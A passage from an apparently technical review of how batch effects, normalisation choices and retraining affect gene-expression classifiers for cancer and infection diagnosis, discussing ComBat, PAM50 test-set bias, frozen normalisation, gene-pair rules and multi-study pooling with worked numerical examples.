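The combination that worked best on GTEx raised the score there by 0.06 but lowered it by 0.22 on the other test set, which came from ICGC and GEO. On that second set, none of the 15 alternatives did better than plain log values. A neural network that other researchers had trained on TCGA showed the same pattern.

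The mix of tissues could explain much of the damage. Liver made up 40% of the ICGC and GEO samples but only 5% of the training samples. FSQN matches each gene's readings in the new data to their distribution in the training data, so only about 5% of the new samples could have high readings for a gene typical of liver, and most of the liver samples would no longer resemble liver. Van and colleagues also suspected imbalance, and retrained with only the six tissues in the test set. This didn't help, but the imbalance remained, with pancreas making up about 4% of the training samples and 39% of the test samples. Differences between the many small studies are another possible cause, since the team treated them as one dataset.

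Even on GTEx, where batch correction helped, some results got worse. The classifier found 1% of the stomach and oesophagus samples before correction and 71% afterwards, but about half of its stomach and oesophagus calls were now wrong. Its sensitivity for pancreas fell from 100% to almost zero across 263 samples, although it still ranked those samples well (AUC 0.96).

The stomach result probably arose from confounding. A sequencing centre in British Columbia processed all of TCGA's stomach and oesophagus samples, and one in North Carolina processed every other tissue. The uncorrected classifier may have learned to recognise samples processed at the Canadian centre, which would not help it classify GTEx samples.

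### When batch and disease overlap

Batch correction can help most when batches differ greatly, but it can also do the most harm then if the classes are unevenly spread across them. Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed (2012), in *Correcting gene expression data*, warn that centring each batch removes much of the difference between two subtypes if each batch contains mostly one subtype.

Of the earlier laboratories, A has 90 cases and 10 controls, and B has 10 cases and 90 controls. If a gene's expression is exactly one unit higher in cases, its average is 0.9 units above the control level in A and 0.1 in B. Subtracting each laboratory's average puts cases at 0.1 in A and 0.9 in B, and controls at −0.9 in A and −0.1 in B. The average difference between cases and controls in the pooled data shrinks from 1 to 0.36. It would be zero if A had only cases and B had only controls.

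In *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2024), Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues measured this effect with a version of ComBat for brain scans. They predicted people's sex and age from the scans, first using sites whose participants differed greatly in sex or age, and then using balanced sites.

| Correction | Sex (AUC), unbalanced sites | Sex (AUC), balanced sites | Age error, unbalanced sites | Age error, balanced sites |
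|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.92 | 6.2 years | 6.3 years |
| Labels not used | 0.70 | 0.92 | 15.9 years | 6.0 years |
| True labels of the test people used | 0.97 | 0.92 | 4.3 years | 6.2 years |
| All data corrected before the split | 0.98 | 0.91 | 3.8 years | 6.0 years |

Batch correction without labels ruined the predictions when the sites were unbalanced. The age model predicted the average age for everyone. When the sites were balanced, correction did no harm but helped little.

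Protecting the labels avoids that loss, but it makes later statistical tests overstate the evidence for group differences, as the earlier example of laboratories A and B showed. Nygaard and colleagues found the same problem when they replaced the data in ComBat's worked example with random numbers. They protected the group labels, as the instructions recommended at the time, and the groups appeared to differ far more often than expected by chance.

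Even a mild imbalance of treated and control samples across batches can change how many genes appear significant after batch correction. The original ComBat paper included a data set of 30 samples in three batches, with 6, 3 and 9 treated samples and 2, 4 and 6 controls. This imbalance reduced the effective sample size by only about 5% according to Nygaard and colleagues' formula. Yet they found 1,003 significant probes after ComBat, compared with 377 when they instead included batch in the statistical test. They recommend spreading the groups evenly across batches or, if the groups are uneven, including batch in the analysis.

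Researchers still protect the labels. *Stage-Stratified Explainable Machine Learning Identifies a Reproducible Transcriptomic Classifier*, an October 2026 paper on colorectal cancer, merged several cohorts using ComBat and protected cancer stage and the difference between tumour and normal tissue. The paper counted the correction as successful if, on a plot, samples no longer grouped by cohort but tumours were still separate from normal tissue. A correction that protects that difference is likely to pass such a test whether or not the difference is real.

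A safer option is to measure some identical samples in every batch. Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed explain that any difference between such replicates must be technical, so the laboratory can subtract the replicates' average instead of the patients' average. This works even if one batch contains only cases. BARA uses three reference samples, which may help explain why it transferred predictions of sex so well. Genes that the disease doesn't affect can serve a similar purpose if researchers know which genes those are.

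### How correction leaks information into the test

Correcting a whole dataset before splitting it lets the test patients influence the training data. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026), which describes software for finding such errors, calls this preprocessing leakage and cites earlier work showing that it can bias cross-validation even when the preprocessing uses no labels. Estimating every correction from the training portion alone, as addon normalization does, prevents this leakage.

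Leakage is worse when the correction uses labels. In Nieto and colleagues' unbalanced age-prediction test, the two methods that used the test subjects' ages cut the error by about two years. This advantage almost disappeared when the sites were balanced. A hospital couldn't reproduce it because the correction requires the age that the model is meant to predict. Soneson and colleagues also showed, using confounded gene-expression data, that cross-validation scores can still be misleading after batch correction.

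Nieto and colleagues propose correcting each test person's data once for every possible label, making a prediction from each version, and using a second model to combine the predictions. In simulated data that contained only site effects, this reduced balanced accuracy from 75–83% to 52–59%, where guessing gives 50%. In the age test, the method's error was 4.1 years with unbalanced sites but 6.3 years with balanced ones, which was no better than using uncorrected data. The method may therefore still have been using site to predict age.

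Using the test samples' gene readings without their diagnoses is easier to defend, since a clinic with a full batch of new patients could do the same. Van and colleagues compared their joint correction with reference-batch ComBat, which leaves the training data unchanged. The GTEx scores were slightly lower with reference-batch ComBat but mostly still better than with no correction, so leakage probably explains little of the improvement from joint correction.

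Patients' diagnoses or outcomes can also leak into the predictions after batch correction. *Ensemble Machine Learning on Bulk RNA-Seq Identifies 17-Gene Signature*, from January 2026, used ComBat to correct data from an outside group of 62 breast cancer patients, then predicted their response to chemotherapy. The AUC was 0.74, and it rose to 0.78 after the scores were recalibrated with isotonic regression. Isotonic regression can give two patients the same score but never reverses their order, so it would normally have little effect on the AUC. Fitting it to the outcomes of the same 62 patients would tend to raise the AUC, so 0.74 is the safer figure.

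### Comparing patients only within their batch

Researchers can also account for batches while training the classifier, instead of correcting the data first. *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction on gene expression estimation* describes this as a one-step method.

Ni and colleagues do this for survival with a method called BatMan. It builds on the Cox model, which gives each patient a risk score, s. Each time a patient relapses, the model calculates how likely it was that this patient, out of everyone still at risk, would be the one:

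probability = e^(s of the patient who relapsed) / sum of e^s over all patients at risk

The model's weights are those that make the observed relapses most likely. BatMan stratifies by batch, so the sum in each relapse's probability covers only patients from the same batch. Suppose two patients have scores of 1 and 0, and the first relapses. The probability that the first relapses rather than the second is e / (e + 1), or 0.73. If their batch adds 3 to both scores, the probability is still 0.73. But if the patients come from different batches and only the second score rises by 3, an ordinary Cox model would calculate 0.12, and its weights would shift to make the observed relapse more likely. Stratifying cancels any fixed offset shared by a batch without having to estimate it, but it does not cancel a change of scale.

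To test the method, the team used tumours whose microRNA a laboratory had measured twice, once with uniform handling and once in several batches. They added the differences between the two sets of measurements, as realistic batch effects, to data from 96 ovarian cancers with simulated survival times. When the models were given the truly predictive microRNAs and the batch effects were unrelated to survival, stratifying by slide (a group of eight arrays) gave C-indexes of 0.79 to 0.89, and ComBat by batch gave 0.72 to 0.83. Quantile normalisation did badly even without batch effects, with a C-index of 0.74 compared with 0.95 for stratification.

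When batch effects in the test data were related to survival, every method did worse, and the best reached C-indexes of only 0.72 to 0.77. In another simulation, no microRNA predicted survival, but batch effects were related to survival in the same way in the training and test data. ComBat and normalisation still produced C-indexes of up to 0.56, compared with the 0.5 expected by chance.

BatMan also did better than ComBat on real data from 466 TCGA patients with ovarian cancer. However, the C-index for a stratified model compares patients only within the same batch, where offsets can't affect the ranking, so part of BatMan's advantage may come from how it was scored.

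Stratification can't make new data fit an old classifier, because it changes how researchers estimate the weights but doesn't change a new patient's readings. It gives a new classifier weights that batch offsets have not distorted, but the next hospital still has to find its own threshold. Stratification also loses data when batches are small, because a batch in which nobody relapses contributes nothing to the weights. The 466 TCGA patients came from 98 batches, an average of fewer than five patients each.

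## How can a single patient's sample be classified on its own?

Most of the corrections described so far need a group of samples, but patients usually come to a clinic one at a time. A laboratory could store samples until it has 40 and normalise them together. Some patients would then wait longer for treatment, and each result would depend partly on which other patients were in the batch.

Suppose a classifier calls a tumour positive if its reading for one gene is above the group's average, and a patient's reading is 9.4. If the laboratory centres the reading by subtracting the average of a group that averages 8.4, the result is +1.0 and the classifier calls the tumour positive. With a group that averages 9.6, the same reading becomes −0.2 and the classifier calls the tumour negative. If the laboratory centres the sample alone, each gene's average is the patient's own reading, so every gene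 becomes 0 and all patients look the same.

In *Avoiding test set bias with rank-based prediction*, Patil, Bachant-Winner and colleagues (2014) use "test-set bias" to mean that a patient's prediction depends on the data of the other patients in the test set. High accuracy on a large test set doesn't rule this out, because researchers usually normalise each patient with only one group and so don't see whether the prediction would change with another.

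### How other patients change a breast cancer subtype

Patil and colleagues (*Bioinformatics*, 2015) measured this bias in PAM50, a widely used classifier that assigns each breast tumour to one of five subtypes: luminal A, luminal B, HER2-enriched, basal-like or normal-like. For each subtype, PAM50 stores a centroid, the average profile of 50 genes in the training tumours of that subtype. It assigns a new tumour to the subtype whose centroid has the highest correlation with the tumour's profile.

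The team took 198 patients from one Affymetrix dataset, scaled each gene's readings across all of them to run from 0 to 1, and recorded each patient's predicted subtype. They then repeated the scaling and prediction in random groups of 2 to 120 patients. In small groups, the share of patients who kept their original subtype varied widely. Scaling was bound to distort the readings in the smallest groups. With two patients, it gives one a 0 and the other a 1 for every gene, however small the difference between them.

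The team also drew groups of 40 patients in which the share of ER-negative tumours (those without oestrogen receptors) ranged from 0% to 100%. Patients were most likely to keep their subtype when that share was near 32%, as in the full dataset. Leek, a member of the team, reports in *A surprisingly tricky issue when using genomic signatures for personalized medicine* (2015) that changing the mix altered up to 30% of the predictions.

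These experiments measured consistency, since the team compared PAM50's labels only with labels PAM50 had assigned earlier. Zhao, Rødland and colleagues (2015) came closer to measuring accuracy in *Molecular subtyping for clinically defined breast cancer subgroups*. They took the tumours that had defined the subtypes in PAM50's training data and classified them again in groups with an unusual mix of patients.

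| Group | Tumours | Errors, ordinary centring | Errors, adjusted centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER-positive only | 54 | 28% | 11% |
| ER-negative only | 64 | 41% | 5% |
| Luminal A only | 23 | 74% | 9% |
| Basal-like only | 57 | 79% | 2% |

When all the tumours in a group had the same subtype, classification after ordinary centring was about as accurate as guessing among the five subtypes. Centring removes whatever the tumours have in common, which is what defines their subtype. An earlier paper, *The removal of multiplicative, systematic bias allows integration of breast cancer gene expression datasets*, describes the same effect in studies with only ER-positive or only ER-negative tumours, each of which seemed to contain a mixture of both after centring.

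The gene for the oestrogen receptor, ESR1, shows how the adjusted version works. Its median in the PAM50 training data is 1.68, and only a fifth of the ER-positive training tumours fall below that. In a Norwegian study of ER-positive tumours, the median is 3.34. Subtracting 3.34 would put half of these tumours below zero, making them look low in oestrogen receptors. Zhao and colleagues instead subtract the 20th percentile of the Norwegian values, 1.3, so about 80% of the tumours stay above zero.

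The adjusted error rates are probably too low, because the adjustments and the tumours came from the same training data. The method also needs a group of patients and their receptor status, so it can't classify one sample alone. But when Zhao and colleagues varied the share of ER-positive tumours, PAM50 made the most errors on data that hadn't been centred at all.

### The dispute over single-sample predictors

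Researchers call PAM50 and two older classifiers, by Sørlie and by Hu and their colleagues, "single sample predictors" because they can assign a new tumour to a subtype without regrouping all the tumours. Weigelt, Mackay and colleagues (2010), in *Breast cancer molecular profiling with single sample predictors*, compared the three on four datasets and found that they often gave the same tumour different subtypes and reliably labelled only basal-like tumours. *Nearest Template Prediction* gives average error rates of 38% to 40% for that comparison, but "error" presumably means disagreement, since nobody knows the true subtypes. Weigelt and colleagues concluded that the predictors were not ready for routine use on individual patients.

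Sontrop, Reinders and Moerland (2016) describe the dispute that followed in *Breast cancer subtype predictors revisited*. Perou and Sørlie, who had helped to develop the predictors, replied with their colleagues that the findings were flawed because Weigelt's team had not centred the data. Weigelt's team then centred the data properly, but agreement did not improve much. Another group also found low agreement in a much larger number of datasets.

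Zhao and colleagues' results confirm the reply's technical point about centring, but that point also means that a "single sample" predictor needs a suitable mix of other samples. A better defence of PAM50 is that its developers deliberately designed it differently from the older predictors, so some disagreement was to be expected. The disagreement still matters for a patient whose treatment depends on which predictor the hospital uses.

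Sontrop and colleagues tested how much of the disagreement would remain if everything else were the same. They processed 22 Affymetrix datasets identically, with 3,908 tumours left after quality control. They trained new predictors only on tumours that received the same label from PAM50 and four other predictors, which they had fitted to the same training data. New predictors of the same type agreed almost perfectly, with a median kappa above 0.8, even when their gene lists or training sets differed. When the type, gene list and training set all differed, the median kappa was 0.74. Much of the original disagreement therefore probably came from differences in how teams had processed the data and built the predictors. Some disagreement remains even under ideal conditions, when predictors must label tumours that are not clear-cut.

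### Freezing the normalisation

One way to avoid test-set bias is to store the normalisation settings from the training data and apply them unchanged to every new sample. If the gene in the first example averaged 8.9 in the training set, a reading of 9.4 always becomes +0.5, regardless of which other patients are tested.

Frozen robust multi-array analysis (fRMA), which McCall, Bolstad and Irizarry published in 2010, adapts RMA to process a single chip on its own. Ordinary RMA uses the chips being processed together to estimate the distribution of brightness and each probe's effect, which is how much brighter or dimmer it tends to read than the gene's other probes. fRMA takes both from a large collection of earlier chips. It matches a new chip's readings to the stored distribution, subtracts each probe's stored effect and averages the results, giving less weight to unreliable probes. Suppose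 a gene's three probes read 9.0, 11.2 and 10.1 after the matching, and their stored effects are −1, +1 and 0. The corrected readings are 10.0, 10.2 and 10.1, so the gene's value is about 10.1.

Patil and colleagues point out that this works only on platforms for which someone has collected many representative samples. It also doesn't remove every laboratory effect. If a laboratory's readings of one gene are always one unit too high, the patient's 9.4 becomes 10.4 and the centred value is +1.5 instead of +0.5, regardless of which other patients are tested.

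Sontrop and colleagues found that their 22 datasets still differed systematically after fRMA, so they rescaled each gene within each dataset. This made each patient's values depend again on the other patients in the dataset. Three datasets contained only ER-positive tumours, so the team had to merge them with more varied datasets before rescaling.

A laboratory can also freeze only the reference used for centring. *Machine learning for RNA sequencing-based intrinsic subtyping of breast cancer* (2020) built fixed references for PAM50 from selected RNA-seq samples. The resulting subtypes matched the published ones for more than 90% of tumours in independent datasets.

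Wu, Huang and Qin (2021), in *Making External Validation Valid for Molecular Classifier Development*, compared frozen and ordinary normalisation using microRNA readings from 96 endometrial and 96 ovarian tumours. As in Ni and colleagues' test of BatMan, a laboratory had measured every tumour twice, and the differences between the two sets of readings served as realistic handling effects. The team could strengthen these effects and add them to the clean data. They trained classifiers to tell the two cancers apart on 128 tumours and tested them on the other 64, repeating this 100 times. They halved the biological differences between the cancers to make the task as hard as a typical clinical one.

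The table shows the average error when the handling effects partly overlapped with cancer type. Guessing would be wrong half the time.

| Normalisation of the test data | Handling very different from training | Moderately different | Slightly different |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 38.7% | 34.2% |
| Median, test samples only | 49.5% | 38.7% | 35.6% |
| Quantile, test samples only | 49.3% | 41.4% | 33.7% |
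| Quantile, training and test samples together | 37.5% | 32.0% | 28.8% |
| Frozen median | 28.4% | 26.5% | 25.5% |
| Frozen quantile | 28.3% | 27.4% | 27.0% |

Normalising the test samples only with one another gave predictions no better than guessing when handling differed greatly, and slightly worse than not normalising them at all. It made the test samples comparable with each other but not with the training data. The frozen methods matched each test sample to the training data, and their error hardly changed as the handling effects grew.

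The benchmark favours the frozen methods, though. The team simulated differences in handling by adding a constant to the training data, and matching each sample's median removes such a shift completely. Larger gene-specific errors would probably have narrowed the gap.

### Removing batch effects from one sample

Parker, Corrada Bravo and Leek (2014), in *Removing batch effects for prediction problems with frozen surrogate variable analysis*, went further and tried to correct gene-specific batch effects in a single sample. Their method, fSVA, doesn't need to know which batch a sample came from. With one hidden batch factor and two classes, its model for the reading of gene i in sample j is roughly

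x(i, j) = baseline + b(i) × s(j) + γ(i) × g(j) + error,

where s(j) is the sample's class (0 or 1), g(j) is the strength of the hidden factor in that sample, called a surrogate variable, and γ(i) is how strongly the factor affects the gene.

The method uses the training data, where the classes are known, to estimate the probability that batch affects a given gene and class does not. It gives the most weight to the genes with the highest probabilities and finds patterns they share across samples, which become the surrogate variables. It then subtracts the estimated effect of these variables, γ × g, from the training data, and a classifier is trained on what remains.

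To correct a new patient's sample, the software adds it to the training data and repeats the search for patterns, using the stored gene weights. This gives the patient's value for the pattern, g. The software then subtracts γ × g from each gene's reading, where γ is the stored coefficient for that gene. If γ is 0.5 and g is 2, a reading of 9.4 becomes 8.4. Parker and colleagues add new samples one at a time because a large group could create patterns of its own.

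In simulations with 100 training samples, 100 new samples and 10,000 genes, fSVA improved accuracy when batch and class were correlated in the training data. The benefit fell away when the correlation exceeded about 0.85, because the method could no longer separate the two. When batch and class were unrelated, the results were mixed.

The gains on real data were mostly small. The team randomly split each of nine microarray studies into training samples and samples treated as new. Accuracy rose significantly in five studies, by one to three percentage points in four of them and by about seven, from 61%, in the fifth. In the remaining four studies, accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points, which could have been due to chance.

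Both halves of each study came from the same laboratories, so this was an easy test of a method meant for new patients. In the 2013 preprint of the same paper, Parker and colleagues explain that fSVA works only if batch effects in the new samples affect the same genes as in the training set, and with similar strength. A new hospital that stores its tissue differently could easily violate that assumption, because the training data would not contain the resulting pattern.

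### Comparing genes within one sample

Rank-based methods avoid stored settings by comparing the expression levels of a patient's genes with one another. The simplest is the top-scoring pair, which *Applications of gene pair methods in clinical research* (2025) traces to Geman and colleagues in 2004. For every pair of genes, the researcher calculates how often gene A has higher expression than gene B in cases and in controls, then keeps the pair with the largest difference between the two frequencies. If A is higher in 90% of cases and 20% of controls, the rule "positive if A > B" has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%.

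This rule gives the same answer after any strictly increasing transformation of both readings, meaning one that always gives a larger output for a larger input. Such a transformation doesn't change which reading is larger, or whether the two are equal. The transformation can differ from patient to patient, provided that both genes in a sample go through the same one.

| What changed | Gene A | Gene B | Call |
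|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.4 | 8.8 | Positive |
| Every reading rises by 2 | 11.4 | 10.8 | Positive |
| Every reading halves | 4.7 | 4.4 | Positive |
| Logs undone | 676 | 446 | Positive |
| Gene A alone reads one unit lower | 8.4 | 8.8 | Negative |

The last row shows the method's weakness, which is that the order of the genes can reverse if the new platform's probe for gene A binds less strongly. The order is certain to hold only if the gap between the genes is larger than the relative error, and here the gap is 0.6 and the error is 1. Centring each gene can also reverse the order, because it subtracts a different number from each, so rank-based rules should use uncentred readings. Saturation can give two genes the same reading even when their expression clearly differs.

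Ranks also discard the size of the difference. A patient whose A is barely above B gets the same call as one whose A is far above B, though the first call is much less certain.

Even a rule based on the order of two genes can overfit, because a chip with 22,283 measurements offers about 248 million pairs to choose from. If every reading were noise, about 121,000 of those pairs would perfectly separate six cases from six controls. Lin, Afsari and colleagues (2009), in *The ordering of expression among a few genes can provide simple cancer biomarkers*, limited the search to the 16 genes that differed most between the classes, which leaves 120 pairs. Across ten cancer studies, the best pairs had an average accuracy of 84%, ranging from 66% to 98%. Rules that used the order of three genes averaged 88% and were more accurate in seven of the ten studies.

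A gene can be useful in such a rule even if the disease doesn't affect it. In one of Lin and colleagues' tasks, identifying breast tumours caused by inherited BRCA1 mutations, accuracy was 77% when all three genes had to differ strongly between the classes and 94% when one of them could be any gene. The best rule used a stable gene whose reading fell between those of two others in tumours with the mutation. A stable gene works as a threshold inside the sample because its reading rises and falls with the patient's other readings. However, always guessing "no mutation" would have been right 79% of the time, and the 94% comes from cross-validation.

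### What rank-based methods give up

A sample can be classified on its own with little loss of accuracy. Patil and colleagues compared two kinds of classifier for tumour grade on 337 patients with Agilent data and 1,992 with Illumina data. One used a method like PAM50's and was trained only on Affymetrix data. The other used five gene pairs and was trained on a mixture of platforms, which may have helped it. The gene pairs did about as well as the PAM50-like method, whether or not the team normalised the data given to that method. In the cross-study test by Buness and colleagues, gene pairs had lower error rates than the standard classifiers.

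Patil and colleagues also built a five-pair replacement for PAM50. They trained it on 1,248 tumours from several platforms and applied it to 6,297 patients from 28 datasets. It agreed fairly well with PAM50 on the three main makes of microarray and less well on older ones. It separated patients by survival about as well as PAM50 did. But the PAM50 labels used for comparison came from scaled data and so had test-set bias, which means some of the disagreements may be PAM50's mistakes.

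Patil and colleagues also suggest running PAM50 without scaling, because it correlates ranks rather than raw values. This seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, who found uncentred data the worst option, probably because PAM50's centroids came from centred data. A gene that is very active in every tumour ranks near the top in raw readings but near the middle after centring, so comparing raw ranks with centred ones makes little sense. Patil and colleagues checked unscaled PAM50 mainly by survival, and groups can still differ in survival when many individual labels are wrong. Training a classifier on uncentred ranks avoids the mismatch.

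Recent comparisons with Prosigna, a commercial version of PAM50 standardized for clinical use, give mixed results. *RNA sequencing-based single sample predictors of molecular subtype and risk of recurrence* (2022) developed predictors for RNA-seq using 7,743 patients. The predictors matched Prosigna's subtype for 80% and 83% of patients in two outside groups of about 100 patients each. They matched its risk category, which matters more for decisions about chemotherapy, for 84% and 68%.

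AIMS classifies each tumour by comparing the expression of pairs of its genes. In *Effect of cross-platform gene-expression, computational methods on breast cancer subtyping in PALOMA-2* (2024), it matched Prosigna for only 54% of 222 patients in the PALOMA-2 drug trial and classified 67% of the basal-like tumours as HER2-enriched. There were probably few basal-like tumours, because the trial enrolled women with ER-positive cancer. Differences between platforms may also explain part of the disagreement.

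In a second trial, called PALLET, AIMS and PAM50 agreed on 69% of 224 samples, although both used RNA-seq data. The disagreements are not necessarily errors by AIMS, because PALLET's patients also had ER-positive tumours, and ordinary centring causes PAM50 to misclassify samples in such a group.

Methods that average the ranks of many genes have another difficulty, because a gene's percentile rank depends on which other genes the platform measures. A gene that ranks 9,000th from the bottom among 10,000 is at the 90th percentile. If a new platform leaves out 5,000 less active genes, the same gene ranks 4,000th among 5,000, at the 80th percentile. *A Single‐Cell‐Derived Proliferative Signature Is Associated With Progression‐Free Survival*, a paper on kidney cancer, scores each patient by the average percentile rank of 20 genes. It cautions that a clinical test would have to deal with such differences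 in gene coverage, and that a common cut-off would need calibration on outside patients. Comparing two genes avoids this problem, but only if the new platform measures both. Only 1,531 of the 29,124 genes in Patil and colleagues' collection were on every platform, so the team also fitted fallback models for patients with missing gene pairs.

A classifier based on ranks can still learn differences between laboratories. Sung, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-study integration of brain cancer transcriptomes reveals organ-level molecular signatures*, used 39 gene pairs to distinguish six brain cancers and normal brain tissue, with 90% accuracy in cross-validation. When they retrained the classifier with glioblastomas from only one of five studies, plus all the samples of the other types, it recognised an average of 38% of the glioblastomas from the other four studies.

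All the data came from similar Affymetrix chips, and the team had reprocessed the raw files in the same way, so differences between platforms can't explain much of the drop. Two of the glioblastoma studies had only 6 and 13 samples. In each training set, all the glioblastomas came from one study and most of the other samples came from elsewhere, so the best pairs may have reflected differences between laboratories rather than between cancers. Training on several glioblastoma studies greatly improved the results, even when the total number of training samples stayed the same.

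## When is retraining needed, and how is it done?

Recalibration and batch correction don't change which genes a classifier uses or their relative weights. If the weights don't suit the new patients, or the new platform can't measure some of the genes, the classifier needs refitting. Refitting takes more patients with known diagnoses than moving a threshold does, so it makes sense to check first whether moving the threshold is enough.

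| What local patients show | What to do | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking is as good as before, but the calls or probabilities are wrong | Recalibrate | Dozens of diagnosed patients to correct a large shift, hundreds or thousands for accurate probabilities |
| The ranking is worse, and refitting the same genes improves it | Re-estimate the weights | Usually hundreds of diagnosed patients, plus others for testing |
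| Some genes are missing or give readings unrelated to the old ones | Choose genes anew | Samples measured on both platforms, plus a large training set that covers many genes |
| Refitted classifiers also rank patients at or near chance | Stop | Enough held-out patients to rule out a useful AUC |

A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the local AUC. With 50 cases and 50 controls, an AUC of 0.85 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.77 to 0.93, so a laboratory couldn't tell whether the classifier's AUC had fallen from an earlier 0.90. With 200 of each, the interval narrows to about 0.81 to 0.89.

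A clear drop may mean that the weights are wrong, or that the local patients are harder to tell apart, for instance because more of them have early disease. To distinguish the two, the laboratory can refit the weights for the same genes on some of its patients and compare the old and new versions on the rest. If the old version gets 0.75 and the new one 0.85, the old weights were the problem. If both get 0.75 and the refit used plenty of patients, new weights won't help.

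Refitting often works when only the platform has changed, as Su and colleagues found. The platelet test for breast cancer is closer to the case in the last row of the table, because Liefaard and colleagues' retrained version did poorly even at the hospital that supplied its training samples. Unless a change in blood handling explains this, another refit with more samples could well fail too.

### Borrowing from the old weights

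An old rule of thumb is to have at least ten patients in the smaller class for every weight being fitted. By that rule, a 29-gene classifier with one weight per gene would need 290 patients with the disease. A clinic where 5% of patients have the disease would have to test about 5,800 people to find that many.

A laboratory with fewer patients can compromise between the old weights and its own estimates:

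new weight = k × local estimate + (1 − k) × old weight, where k = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the local estimate, and τ is the standard deviation of the gene's true weight across hospitals. Suppose gene A's old weight is 2, the local estimate is 1, and both SE and τ are 0.5. Then k is 0.5 and the new weight is 1.5. With four times as many patients, SE falls to 0.25, k rises to 0.8 and the new weight is 1.2.

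Estimating τ, the variation in a gene's weight between studies, requires several studies of the same disease, so one hospital's data aren't enough. If the weight hardly varies between studies, the old weight is probably safe to keep.

### Pooling studies or combining separate models

Researchers who have several studies can pool all the patients and fit one model. They can also fit a model in each study and average the predictions, which avoids comparing readings from different laboratories during training but leaves each model with few patients.

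Rashid, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Between-Study Heterogeneity for Improved Replicability in Gene Signature Selection*, propose a third approach that keeps only the effects the studies share. Their inputs are gene pairs, so x(i, j) is 1 if the first gene of pair j reads higher than the second in patient i, and 0 otherwise. For a patient in study k, the score is

s(i) = sum over all pairs j of (β(j) + a(k, j)) × x(i, j).

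The weight β(j) is common to all studies, and a(k, j) is study k's deviation from it, which averages zero across studies. One penalty removes pairs whose common weight is close to zero, and another removes deviations that the data don't support. The model uses only β to predict for a patient from a new study.

The team compared the approaches in simulations with two predictors, each with a true average weight of 2. The table shows the results for 500 patients in ten studies. The error is the median gap between a new patient's outcome (0 or 1) and the predicted probability, so always predicting 50% would give 0.5.

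| Variance of the weights between studies | Weight estimated by pooling | Weight estimated by shared effects | Error, single-study models | Error, pooling | Error, shared effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.85 | 2.01 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.93 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.81 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

Pooling studies clearly worked better than training on one, but it underestimated the weights, because mixing steep and flat relationships gives one that is flatter than their average. If a predictor has a weight of 4 in one study and 0 in another, a patient with a reading of 1 has a probability of 0.98 in the first and 0.50 in the second. The average probability is 0.74, which corresponds to a weight of about 1, although the average weight is 2.

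The shared-effects model's advantage over pooling is less impressive than it looks, because more confident predictions can lower the median error on their own. If a model puts most patients on the right side of 50%, multiplying all its scores by a constant above 1 lowers the median error without changing the ranking. In the middle row, the shared-effects weights are 1.37 times the pooled ones. Multiplying the pooled scores by 1.37 would cut their error from 0.25 to about 0.18, which accounts for the whole difference between the two models. The extra confidence may also be unjustified. In the example with weights of 4 and 0, a patient from an unknown study has an average probability of 0.74, but a model with the average weight of 2 would predict 0.88.

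There was a stronger case for using the shared-effects model to choose predictors. In a test with ten studies and the largest variation, the team mixed the two real predictors with 48 useless ones. The shared-effects model selected an average of 1.97 real predictors and 1.75 false ones, while pooling selected 1.25 real and 2.71 false. Models trained on single studies selected an average of only 0.11 real predictors. With weaker predictors, the shared-effects model still found more of the real ones than pooling did, but it also selected more false ones.

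Rashid and colleagues then used four real datasets to recognise an aggressive "basal-like" cancer subtype. Two datasets covered pancreatic cancer, one breast cancer and one bladder cancer; two came from microarrays and two from RNA-seq. The team held out each dataset in turn. Averaging the predictions of separate models did much worse than pooling the data, and the shared-effects model did best. However, it was only slightly better than pooling when the team used a different method to shortlist gene pairs. The team also appears to have selected the pairs using all four datasets, including the held-out one, so the reported errors are probably too low.

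Training on the microarray datasets and testing on the RNA-seq ones, or the reverse, didn't change performance dramatically. The team still advises caution about mixing platforms, because a microarray can give the wrong order for two genes' expression levels.

### Does more data from different sources help?

In *Can Survival Prediction Be Improved By Merging Gene Expression Data Sets?* (2009), Yasrebi, Sperisen and colleagues used data on 1,324 breast tumours, from eight studies and three microarray technologies, to build 100-gene signatures to predict death or relapse.

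Training on merged studies often improved prediction in a study left out of training, a benefit that cross-validation did not show. When the researchers held out a whole study and predicted survival in it, the signature trained on the merged remainder beat about three out of four signatures trained on a single study. The gain for relapse was also partial. In cross-validation for overall survival, the merged data had an AUC of 0.68, while the single studies had AUCs between 0.55 and 0.77, with an average of 0.69. However, the merged signature was tested on patients from every study, while each single-study signature was tested only on patients from its own.

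A drawback of merging is that it keeps only the genes that every platform measures. In one study, a single gene, CYB5D1, predicted survival with an AUC of 0.80, better than any larger signature, but it was missing from the merged data because several of the other platforms didn't measure it. The 0.80 is probably an overestimate, since it was the best result among many combinations of datasets and signature sizes, and the gene's AUC was only 0.68 in another study.

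The researchers also compared two ways of putting the studies on one scale, ComBat and simple standardising. ComBat mixed samples from different studies much better on plots, but the two methods gave about equally good predictions. So a plot where the batches blend well is weak evidence that a merged dataset will train a better classifier.

Earlier results are consistent with this. Adding studies helped Buness and colleagues only slightly, but it helped Sung and colleagues a great deal, perhaps because it broke the link between laboratory and disease. Pooling probably helps most when such a link exists or when each study is very small. It can't help much when gene expression barely predicts the outcome.

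### How TriVerity moved from microarrays to a new instrument

The best-documented case of retraining for a new platform is TriVerity, a blood test for emergency departments made by Inflammatix. It measures 29 messenger RNAs and gives separate scores for the likelihood of bacterial infection, the likelihood of viral infection and the risk of severe illness. Inflammatix's Myrna instrument copies the RNA at a constant temperature, using loop-mediated isothermal amplification (LAMP), and gives a result in about 30 minutes.

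*Development of Machine Learning Classifiers for Blood-based Diagnosis and Prognosis* (Buturović, Mayhew and colleagues, 2024) describes about six years of development at Inflammatix, where all the authors worked. The first data from the instrument arrived only about six months before the company had to finalize the design, so the team trained on existing data. The infection classifier had 4,306 training samples from 47 studies, and about 98% of the training data came from microarrays. For most of the project, the team used NanoString measurements in place of data from the instrument.

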